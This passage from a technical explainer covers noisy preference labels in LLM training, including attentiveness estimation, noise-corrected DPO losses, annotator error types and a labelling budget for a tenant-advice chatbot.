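Gold questions and repeated pairs don't suit ordinary chatbot users, because users choose their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from two models of unequal quality. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than those who click at random:

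P(user chooses the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, which works like θ in the effort model, and μ is the stronger model's win rate among fully attentive users. If μ is 74%, a user with η = 0.5 chooses the stronger model 62% of the time.

The estimation resembles Dawid-Skene. The developer starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, uses each user's choices to calculate how attentive they probably are, revises the guess, and repeats. The developer then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive.

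The choices alone can't determine both η and μ. If users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, they may all be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ at 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of expert labels. With 50 labels, an estimate of 74% could be off by 12 points. An error that size would distort the estimates of η but not the ranking of users who have judged equally many pairs.

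Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users, with a reward model in place of an attentive person. The table shows how often a model trained with DPO beat its starting version.

| Models that users compared | μ | Trained on all users | Trained on users who seemed attentive | Trained on users who were attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
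| Qwen 7B and itself | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method gained nothing when the two models were equal, as the formula predicts. Real users would also share some errors. If the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who judges only by length will look attentive. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style will look careless.

### Noise-corrected DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the training loss instead of the labels. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and the DPO loss for a pair is small when the model already favors the chosen answer. If a fraction ε of labels are swapped at random, the corrected loss, called rDPO, is

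[(1 − ε) × loss(chosen over rejected) − ε × loss(rejected over chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts what the swapped labels add on average, so across many pairs the loss is what correct labels would have given.

An older method, cDPO or label smoothing, adds the second term instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide. This makes the model less confident in every label. The table applies all three losses, with ε = 0.15, to the earlier pair on which 60% of careful annotators prefer the shorter answer. It shows how much support for that answer a model would learn from each loss with unlimited data.

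| Loss | 30% of labels random | 30% always for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57% | 42% |
| cDPO | 55% | 44% |
| rDPO | 60% | 39% |

rDPO restores the true 60% preference when the bad labels are random, but if annotators share a habit of judging by length that reverses the preference, it corrects the reversed preference as if noise had weakened it, which moves the result further in the wrong direction.

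The correction also amplifies ordinary sampling error. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their bound on the error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), so keeping the bound constant takes about twice as many pairs when 15% of labels are swapped and 25 times as many when 40% are. Their theory assumes the developer knows ε. In practice they tune it on held-out data, which can mislead if those labels contain the same errors.

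### Corrected losses and reliability weights in 2026

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that they say works without an exact noise rate. If Δ is the margin in favor of the chosen answer, it is

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], with a = ε / (1 − ε)

Their proof that setting ε too high does no harm assumes that every pair has a certain winner. On the 60–40 pair with 30% random labels, ε = 0.15 gives the correct 60%, but overestimating the noise at ε = 0.4 would give 85%, turning a mild preference into a strong one.

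Wang and colleagues used the loss to train a small Llama model on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, and GPT-5 judged how often the trained model beat its starting version. With 40% of the labels swapped, the win rate was 70% with DPO, 71% with cDPO, 84% with rDPO and 86% with the new loss. On a dataset of summaries with 40% of the labels swapped, it was 56% with DPO, 77% with both rDPO and the new loss, and 83% with Dr. DPO, another robust method.

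*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair its own weight instead of assuming one noise rate for all pairs. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 removes its effect and 0 reverses it. The method, RW-DPO, first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts, retrains, and repeats. The table gives win rates, judged by a reward model, against a model trained with DPO on the unswapped labels, so 50% means the two are equally good.

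| Method | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods did very well, but probably not by identifying which labels were wrong. RW-DPO reduced the weights of only about 30% of the swapped labels, along with 11–13% of the unswapped ones. PLC-DPO, which mixes each label with its opposite, did just as well while spreading its corrections evenly over swapped and unswapped pairs. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were swapped, so some of their advantage may come from preventing the model from fitting any label too closely.

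These experiments swapped labels at random. Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which swaps depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as they would if annotators habitually chose by length. They measured error as the angle between the true and learned directions of preference. This averaged about 9 degrees after training on correct labels. With swapped labels, DPO's error was 34 degrees, and the best correction reduced it only to 32.

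Wang and colleagues argue that their loss extends to noise that depends on content if the developer sets ε above the highest noise rate for any pair. They didn't test this, and the theory requires every noise rate to be below 50%. A habit of choosing by length breaks that condition on any pair where it reverses the preference.

### Why flips on close pairs can't be undone

A label that favors the worse answer may be a swap or a sincere minority choice. Luo and colleagues prove that on close pairs one label isn't enough to tell which, even if the developer knows the true difference in reward, d. If swapped and unswapped labels are equally common, the lowest possible rate of mistakes in telling them apart is

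1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 40% for a pair on which careful people split 60–40, and 5% when they split 95–5.

With a more realistic swap rate of 15%, a label for the less popular answer is a swap 77% of the time on the 95–5 pair, so reversing it usually helps. On the 60–40 pair, such a label is a swap only 21% of the time, so reversing it would usually replace a sincere choice. Identifying every swap in a set of 10,000 pairs would require differences between the answers so large that only about one careful person in 10,000 would choose the less popular one.

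Wu's experiment with selective swaps suggests that errors on close pairs also do the most damage. If so, no training correction can detect the most damaging errors, and the developer needs more labels on close pairs.

### Remedies for each failure

The table combines these results with those of earlier sections. It gives the usual pattern for each type of annotator, and one person may fit several rows.

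| Annotator | Type of error | Telltale sign | Remedy that helps | Remedy that fails or backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Independent, if answer positions are random | Mistakes on obvious pairs, impossibly fast choices | Accuracy bonus, Dawid-Skene, noise-corrected loss | Higher pay per task with no check on quality |
| Satisficing | Often shared, such as favoring length | Chooses the longer answer even when it is padded or wrong | Clear rules, gold questions with better short answers | More votes, bonuses for agreement or consistency |
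| Fatigued | Mostly independent, rising during a session | Accuracy falls late in sessions and recovers after rest | Shorter sessions, random order | A high pass mark, which tired people may give up on |
| Anchored | Shared, toward the suggestion | Errors match the suggestion | Judging before seeing it | More annotators who see the same suggestion |
| Chatbot-copying | Shared, toward the chatbot's preferences | Copied prompts, agreement that a chatbot's labels explain | Request not to use AI, conditioned peer prediction | Easy gold questions, bonuses for agreement |
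| Strategic | Directed | Errors favor one outcome and don't respond to pay | Declared interests, the median rule for ratings | Accuracy bonuses, weighting by overall accuracy |

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a housing charity has $10,000 to collect preference pairs for a chatbot that advises tenants. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) paid MTurk workers $16 an hour, or $2.55 for five judgments of model answers. It paid the same for a screening task, plus $4 to everyone it accepted. At these prices, and leaving out platform fees, the charity could spend its money in this order:

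| Step | Spending | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten hours of a housing lawyer's time for instructions and 100 gold questions | $1,000 |
| 2 | Screening 60 candidates and accepting 30 | $273 |
| 3 | Pilot with 40 gold questions each, offering half the group a $10 bonus | up to $762 |
| 4 | Main round of 300 labels each, including 30 gold questions | $4,590 |
| 5 | Bonus of $75 each for getting at least 25 of those 30 right | up to $2,250 |
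| 6 | About 2,200 further labels on the closest pairs | $1,125 |

The lawyer comes first because no later step can correct a shared misunderstanding of tenancy law or a habit of choosing longer answers. The shorter answer should be better in half of the gold questions. Screening comes next because it costs only about $9 per person accepted.

The pilot shows whether the bonus, the largest optional expense, is worthwhile. Under the effort model, a label's value is proportional to θ², and the bonus adds up to 49% to the cost of each label in the main round. The bonus pays for itself if it raises θ from 0.7 to about 0.85. It doesn't if annotators already judge 90% of pairs carefully, because even perfect care would then raise a label's value by only 23%. If the pilot shows no effect, the $2,250 for bonuses could buy 4,400 more labels instead.

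The bonus won't stop all guessing. Someone who guesses on 30% of the pairs saves time worth about $46 but loses about $36 on average, because her chance of the bonus falls from almost 100% to 51%. The charity should therefore hand out work in batches of 100 and stop giving it to people who do badly, so that guessers also risk losing future work.

Several protections cost little or nothing. The charity can ask whether annotators are landlords or work for letting agencies, tell them not to use AI, and show the pairs in random order. It can also limit daily hours. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) set a six-hour daily limit to prevent fatigue, but didn't test whether it worked. Nobody sees a model's suggestions in this project, so the charity needn't spend anything on preventing annotators from anchoring on them.

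The further labels come after the main round because the charity needs a first reward model to find the closest pairs. The charity should train on every label it collects for those pairs, not on the majority vote. A noise-corrected loss comes last. It adds no labeling cost, and the gold scores provide a noise rate, ε. For example, an average score of 90.5% implies that annotators guess on 10% of pairs, so ε is 0.05. At that rate the correction makes little difference, and the charity should keep it only if the resulting model does better on pairs the lawyer has judged.
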